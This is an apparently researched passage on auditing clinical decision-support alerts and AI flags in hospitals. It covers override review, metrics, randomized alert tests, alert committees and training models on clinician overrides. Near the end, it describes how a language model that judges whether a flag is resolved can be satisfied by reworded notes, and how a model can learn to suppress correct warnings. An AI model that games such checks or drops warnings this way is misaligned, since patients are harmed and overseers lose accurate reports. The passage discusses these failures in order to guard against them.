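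The counterargument is that recording the reason for an override protects a careful clinician. In *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*, the patient-safety researcher Dean Sittig advises that the record show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. The clinician may still be wrong, he says, but "it is now more of a judgment error than simple carelessness". A note also helps the clinician remember the reason. A lawyer in Relias Media's *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* asks how an emergency physician could recall the basis for an override when a lawsuit arrives months or years later.

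This reply is convincing when the doctor gives a reason for the override, but not when the doctor only clicks to acknowledge the warning, because the click records the warning but not the doctor's reasoning. A written reason can also backfire if the doctor promises to monitor the patient and nobody does, as often happened in the Harvard-linked practices, because the log then contains a promise that wasn't kept.

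The radiology experiment on reading scans twice supports both sides. When participants saw evidence of extra care, the share who sided with the patient fell by 22 percentage points, even though the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions and the patient suffered the same brain damage. A routine can therefore make a doctor look more careful without making the patient any safer. The objection is much weaker when the reason for an override leads to an action that protects the patient, such as booking a blood test. It is largely right when a hospital requires only a click and never corrects its false flags.

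### Reviewing an override fairly

A hospital needs a written policy for judging individual overrides, and clinicians should see it before the flags go live. The policy should first define what triggers a review. Serious harm, a colleague's concern and selection in a random sample are good triggers, but a high number of overrides alone is not.

Reviewers should judge the decision by what the doctor could have known at the time. They need the draft, the patient data and the flag exactly as they appeared on screen, along with the share of similar flags that have been correct. At least one reviewer should work in the same specialty. Where possible, reviewers should reach a first judgement before learning what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. The doctor should then have a chance to explain.

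The same standards should apply to people who agreed with the software. Stopping a drug the patient needed because of a wrong flag, or refusing a release without reading the record, deserves as much attention as a bad override. Otherwise, clinicians will learn that obeying the software is safer for them. AB 2575 took this approach by protecting both workers who relied on the output and those who overrode it.

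Each review should also examine the hospital's part, including whether the flag was clear, whether someone could have released the block in time, and whether the hospital already knew that most flags of this kind were false. An honest mistake should normally lead to a correction or coaching. Discipline should be for conduct such as entering a false reason or repeatedly ignoring serious flags after a warning. The doctor should receive the findings in writing and be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the review. The hospital should get legal advice on whether a court could obtain the reviewers' notes, and tell clinicians the answer.

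In the warfarin case, reviewers with the full log would probably find Dr A's override appropriate, even though the man bled. They would then ask the clinic that postponed the first blood test why it did so, and whether anyone there could see the reason for the original date.

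## Checking the block after launch and changing it

A review of Dr A's override can explain one patient's bleed, but it can't show whether the block protects patients in general. To find out, the hospital has to follow the flag from its first day and decide in advance which results would make it change the block. Many hospitals don't seem to do this. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, Zheng, Van Dort and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people who had set up or maintained medication alerts at six Australian hospitals how effective the alerts were. None of them could support their answer with data. Those alerts were rule-based, like nearly all the flags in published accounts of managing them after launch.

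### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 100 documents | A fault or change in the checker | A fall may mean safer drafts or missed problems |
| Override rate | Which flags to examine first | It is high both when flags are wrong and when nobody reads them |
| Share of overrides judged appropriate | The quality of doctors' decisions | It depends on the reviewers' criteria and leaves out bad advice that doctors followed |
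| Time to dismissal | Flags that close too fast to read | A doctor may recognise a familiar flag at once |
| Promised monitoring actually done | Whether the reasons doctors give are true | A test done too late may still count |
| Time to release | Whether enough people can release a block | An average hides the worst nights, and a fast release may be a careless one |
| Treatment delayed | The harm a hard block does | Abandoned orders may not appear in the data |
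| Orders placed by other routes | Avoidance of the block | Paper and telephone orders are hard to trace |

Even a simple count of flags can mislead. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert that fired 12,872 times a week before a redesign and 42,527 times a week after it, but clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods.

An override also doesn't always lead to an order. In *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested an alert at UCLA Health that discouraged doctors from repeating the HbA1c blood-sugar test within 30 days. Doctors dismissed the alert 34 times saying the patient still needed the test, but in 16 of those cases they never signed the order.

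The hospital should separately measure whether clinicians keep their promises to act later, because such promises can account for most overrides. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* evaluated an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease. Clinicians gave a reason such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" or "will review chart" for 661 of 742 overrides (89%). For the warfarin flag, the hospital should count the patients whose INR result arrived by the promised day.

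To find delayed treatment, someone should check, the day after each hard block, whether the patient received the drug or a suitable alternative. A search of completed orders would have missed the Philadelphia patients, because their doctors never finished ordering.

Avoidance is the hardest to see. With infusion pumps, nurses can bypass the dose limits by not using the drug library, and *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found that sites with more alerts tended to use the library less (correlation −0.24). Library use had almost no correlation with attempts to exceed hard limits (−0.02), so hard limits may not be what nurses avoid. The first correlation is weak, though, and can't show that alerts caused the avoidance.

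### Reviewing a sample of overrides

Suppose the hospital draws 100 overrides at random and reviewers judge 30 of them inappropriate. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the share and *n* is the sample size, is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

This gives a range of 21% to 39%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives about 22% to 40%. Either way, the hospital knows the problem is substantial but not whether it affects a quarter of overrides or a third.

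Comparing two samples is harder. If reviewers find 20 inappropriate overrides in the next 100, the apparent improvement is ten percentage points, but the interval for the difference runs from a 22-point improvement to a 2-point worsening. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 30% to 20%, the hospital would need about 290 overrides in each sample. At 585 flags per 10,000 summaries, collecting both samples would take at least 10,000 summaries.

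Serious harm is rare enough that a review of overrides can miss it. If reviewers follow 300 overrides and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (three divided by the sample size). For a flag that doctors override 600 times a year, that rate would mean six injured patients a year. Finding no harm in 300 overrides is therefore reassuring for a flag about rashes, but not for one about fatal overdoses.

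These formulas assume that the overrides are independent. If five doctors made most of them, the sample reflects those five more than the hospital, so limiting the number of cases from each doctor helps. Reviewers should wait until any promised test is due before reviewing a case. They also need a sample of accepted flags, because the overrides won't include wrong flags that led doctors to stop useful drugs.

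### Testing a change fairly

A fairer test than a before-and-after comparison gives the change to some clinicians and not others over the same period.

*Pseudorandomized Testing of a Discharge Medication Alert to Reduce Free-Text Prescribing* shows how easily a hospital can test an alert. Doctors and other prescribers at an American children's hospital sometimes typed discharge prescriptions as free text instead of filling in the fields for dose, route and frequency, which bypassed the software's dose checks. The researchers built an alert that appeared when someone tried to sign such a prescription. The software showed it to prescribers with even user numbers, who could acknowledge it and continue. For those with odd numbers, the software only logged when the alert would have appeared.

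Over 28 weeks, prescribers overrode 90% of the 345 visible alerts. Encounters led to a free-text prescription 83% of the time in the visible group and 90% of the time in the silent group (p = 0.01), which amounts to about 22 fewer encounters with a free-text prescription. Preventing each of these took roughly 16 interruptions and nine minutes of screen time. Prescribers who saw the alert kept attempting free-text prescriptions as often as the others, so they apparently hadn't changed their habits.

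The p-value makes the result look more certain than it is, because a few people triggered many of the alerts. Nine obstetricians in the visible group triggered 134 alerts, and nine in the silent group triggered 224. The study also found that the hospital had a better remedy than the alert. It could correct prescribers' own saved lists, which were the source of 165 of 180 free-text ibuprofen prescriptions.

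Sarkisian and colleagues object that assigning people by odd and even numbers is predictable and can't balance the groups on important characteristics. Using the same digit in every test would also put the same people in the visible-alert group each time. A random number generator avoids the predictability and repetition. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* used one to assign clinicians to a visible or silent alert.

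UCLA's software randomised each patient to a visible or silent alert when a doctor started the order. Doctors signed 18 orders for the 172 patients with the visible alert and 104 for the 161 with the silent one. Without the silent group, UCLA might have credited the alert with preventing 90% of the repeat tests, even though doctors would have left about 35% of the orders unsigned anyway.

A silent group is harder to justify for a severe flag because it withholds a warning about a possibly dangerous order. The hospital can instead randomly assign doctors to one of two visible designs, such as an acknowledgement or a list of specific reasons, and compare the results. It should choose the main outcome beforehand. For the warfarin flag, this could be the share of flagged patients who go home with both drugs and have no INR result by day four. Someone outside the project should be able to stop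 the test early, as the ethics board did in Philadelphia.

A new model or prompt can run in shadow mode beside the current one. Suppose the current version flags 58 of 1,000 summaries and the new one flags 45, with 35 flagged by both. Reviewers can compare the versions by judging only the 33 summaries that just one version flagged. This won't reveal problems that both versions miss, so the hospital also needs its sample of unflagged documents.

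### Strengthening, weakening or retiring a block

| Decision | Evidence that should prompt it |
|---|---|
| Move up to a stronger block | Dangerous orders still pass, a better soft block hasn't stopped them, and the share of correct flags is above the break-even share even at the bottom of its confidence interval |
| Move down to a weaker block | The share of correct flags is below the break-even share even at the top of its interval |
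| Take the flag out of use | Care is no better than with a silent version, or the hospital has removed the cause of the problem |
| Suspend the block at once | It has dangerously delayed a treatment, or a fault is producing false flags |
| Retest | The model, prompt, note template, drug list or clinical guideline has changed, or the number of flags has jumped or dropped |

After launch, the hospital can replace the guesses in the break-even formula with its own figures. Suppose reviewers find that 15 of 100 hard-block flags are correct, with an interval of 9% to 23%. With the earlier invented inputs, and a delay doing a fifth as much harm as a wrong order, the break-even share was 7%. That is below the whole interval, so the hard block should stay. But if the hospital finds from its log that slow releases delay 60% of right orders, the break-even share rises to 14%, inside the interval. The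 hospital should then speed up the releases or review more flags before deciding whether to keep the hard block.

*Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes a change to a weaker alert at the University of Iowa's hospital. The hospital had an interruptive alert about patients whose medicines had been on hold for more than 48 hours. After the hospital replaced it with a passive notice, clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months. The median hold lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 after, a difference that could easily be chance. The study had no control group and can't rule out a small worsening, but the interruptive alert had apparently done very little to shorten holds.

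Retesting matters because faults can last a long time. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced faults in rule-based systems to software upgrades, changed codes and rules disabled by accident. Alerts that stopped appearring were particularly hard to detect because doctors rarely complain when a warning is missing.

The weekly count can reveal a fault in a common flag. At 1,400 summaries a week, the imaginary hospital would expect about 82 flags, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 55 or above 109. A rare flag, such as one for methotrexate, may not appear for weeks even when it works. The hospital can test a flag like that every morning with a fictional patient whose draft should always trigger it, and call an engineer if it doesn't.

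### Committees that manage alerts

In most hospitals, a committee is responsible for these decisions. *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing?* (2021), from the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, advises reviewing each new alert after one, three and six months. It also describes the "number needed to remind", a useful measure of how many reminders it takes to produce one recommended action. For alerts about drugs that are risky for older people, the number was 2.7 in geriatric clinics and 7.4 in primary care.

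Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee recruited its own clinicians to review its alerts and offered prizes. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, called Clickbusters. Volunteers took each alert through ten steps, which included reading its logic and override comments, checking the clinical evidence, talking to the people who received it, and testing any revision. Vanderbilt's *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) reports that in two three-month rounds they reviewed 84 alerts, turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged.

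The number of alerts fell by more than 70,000 a week, or about 15%. The medical center's account describes all of these as interruptive, but McCoy and colleagues counted only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week before the programme began, so most of the reduction must have been in alerts that didn't interrupt anyone. The figures don't measure whether patients were safer.

A committee can save a lot of work by starting with the alerts that clinicians override most. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. They excluded drug-interaction and allergy alerts. The most overridden alert asked doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and clinicians overrode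 it 99% of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished.

One of the 11 alerts, about patients in the wrong type of infection isolation, began firing much more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic. Interviews with ward staff and managers pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19. An AI flag could go wrong in the same way if conditions in the hospital change, even when the model stays the same.

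Committees can also protect bad alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital described monthly meetings about alerts, usually ones that clinicians accepted 1% of the time or less. The hospital retired at most two a month from a pool of thousands, partly because the group that had requested an alert was usually the one asked to approve its retirement. The administration counted an alert as successful if it appeared when it was programmed to. A hospital can avoid this by giving every new flag an expiry date and renewing it only if its sponsors show that it works.

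### Angry comments as fault reports

Doctors often use the override box to complain about alerts. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues investigated whether such complaints at Partners HealthCare in Boston were justified. For each of the 120 alert rules with at least ten typed comments, they compared up to 50 comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. Sixty-two rules were broken, and another 13 failed to account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules made up more than a quarter of all active rules.

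One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but doctors wrote that the potassium was normal. The rule had been misreading results that contained a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the repair, it produced 474 alerts a week instead of 977. Another rule, which drew the comment "you are stupid", recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol.

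The researchers also tried to find faulty rules automatically. Ranking rules by how often they attracted comments did worse than chance. Ranking them by the share of their comments that contained irritated words or punctuation did much better, and 16 of the top 20 rules were faulty. A trained classifier found 17, which hardly justified the extra work. Partners began emailing each day's comments to the team that maintained the rules, with the irritated ones highlighted.

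Reading doctors' comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which a weekly count would miss. It can't reveal flags that fail to appear, and it only works if the comments are intelligible. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 68% of the reasons typed at the two Saudi hospitals mentioned earlier were nonsense, such as "CCCC".

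Comments may be even more useful for AI flags, since nobody can inspect a language model's logic the way Aaron and colleagues inspected a rule. If three doctors write "doesn't take warfarin, that's his wife", the model is probably misreading family details in the notes. A language model can help sort large numbers of comments, and *Why do users override alerts?* describes using one to summarise 3,919 comments. A person should still read the originals before changing a severe flag.

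### Training a model on overrides

If overrides are this informative, developers could train the AI system on them directly. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* reviews earlier attempts to refine alerts, including models that predict how physicians will respond. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious method for AI systems that recommend treatment for chronic diseases. They use each override as preference data for training, much as chatbot developers train models on people's choices between two answers.

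They argue that developers must first distinguish five reasons for an override. The doctor may know something that isn't in the record, disagree on clinical grounds, lack the time or staff to act, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the advice. Only a clinical disagreement is direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

Treating all overrides alike can lead to what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 70% of clinicians reject a correct recommendation because they don't feel able to carry it out, and the model learns to stop making it. Their remedy is to give more weight to capable clinicians:

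weight = base weight + slope × capability

In a simplified vote with invented numbers, 70 clinicians with a capability of 0.2 reject the advice and 30 with a capability of 0.9 accept it. Each vote's weight is a base weight plus the slope times the clinician's capability. With a slope of 1, acceptance wins 30 to 21 if the base weight is 0.1, but rejection wins 49 to 42 if it is 0.5. The method therefore works only if someone chooses the weights well.

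Estimating capability is also partly circular. The system rates clinicians as more capable when its model predicts their choices well, so a doctor who is right to disagree with a bad model could lose influence over it. Singh and colleagues recognise this and propose testing the trained model against patients' outcomes, which they keep out of the training. They have not yet published results that validate the method.

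Careless responses are a particular danger for safety flags. A model trained to predict how Penda's clinicians responded to red flags would reproduce many unjustified decisions. Careless acceptance is also misleading, because a naive system would count it as agreement. One clinician in the paper's opening example accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them.

The worst error would also be hard to detect. If doctors keep dismissing the warfarin flag and the model stops raising it, there are no more overrides to reveal the mistake, and the falling override rate looks like an improvement while patients go home without blood tests. It is safer to train only on cases that independent reviewers have judged, including those where doctors accepted the flag. The system should also keep logging the flags it has learned to suppress, so that reviewers can check a random sample.

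### When the numbers improve and care doesn't

Almost any of the eight measures can improve without helping a patient. A manager can lower the override rate by pressing doctors to accept flags, but some doctors will then accept the flag and reorder the drug. Pharmacists can shorten release times by approving requests without reading them. A vendor can reduce the number of flags by making the model less sensitive.

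A measure is especially easy to satisfy when the people or software responsible for a result also judge it. *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Chongqing whose checker combines fixed rules with machine learning and lets doctors submit a flagged prescription to a pharmacist for release. The share of outpatient prescriptions rated reasonable rose from 92.53% to 96.35% after the system's warnings, and to 99.94% after the pharmacists' review. The system and the hospital's own pharmacists apparently supplied the ratings, so any prescription they wrongly let through would have counted as reasonable. The improvement may be real, but 99.94% isn't an independent measure of safety.

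When a language model checks whether a flag has been resolved, a clinician may be able to clear it by changing the note without changing the care. Suppose a doctor adds "INR to be monitored" to the summary without booking a test, and the model that raised the warfarin flag marks the problem as resolved. If colleagues copy the phrase and someone adds it to the discharge template, the share of unresolved flags will fall even if doctors book no more tests. Penda's "left in red" rate has this weakness, which is why the physicians' separate ratings mattered. If developers then tune the model to increase the share of resolved flags, they may make flags even easier to clear through wording alone.

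Using a second model as the judge helps only a little, because it reads the same text and may accept the same phrase. The hospital needs evidence that the doctor can't change by rewording the summary, such as laboratory results, pharmacy dispensing records, and later visits for bleeding. Clinicians who don't know the model's verdict should also review a random sample of patients, including some whose flags the model marked as resolved and some it never flagged. These reviewers shouldn't report to the team whose results they check, and the developers shouldn't train the model on the sample.

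Suppose the model marks 90 of 100 warfarin flags as resolved. If dispensing and laboratory records show that only 50 of those patients received a safer antibiotic or had an INR test by day four, the hospital should report 50 resolved flags.
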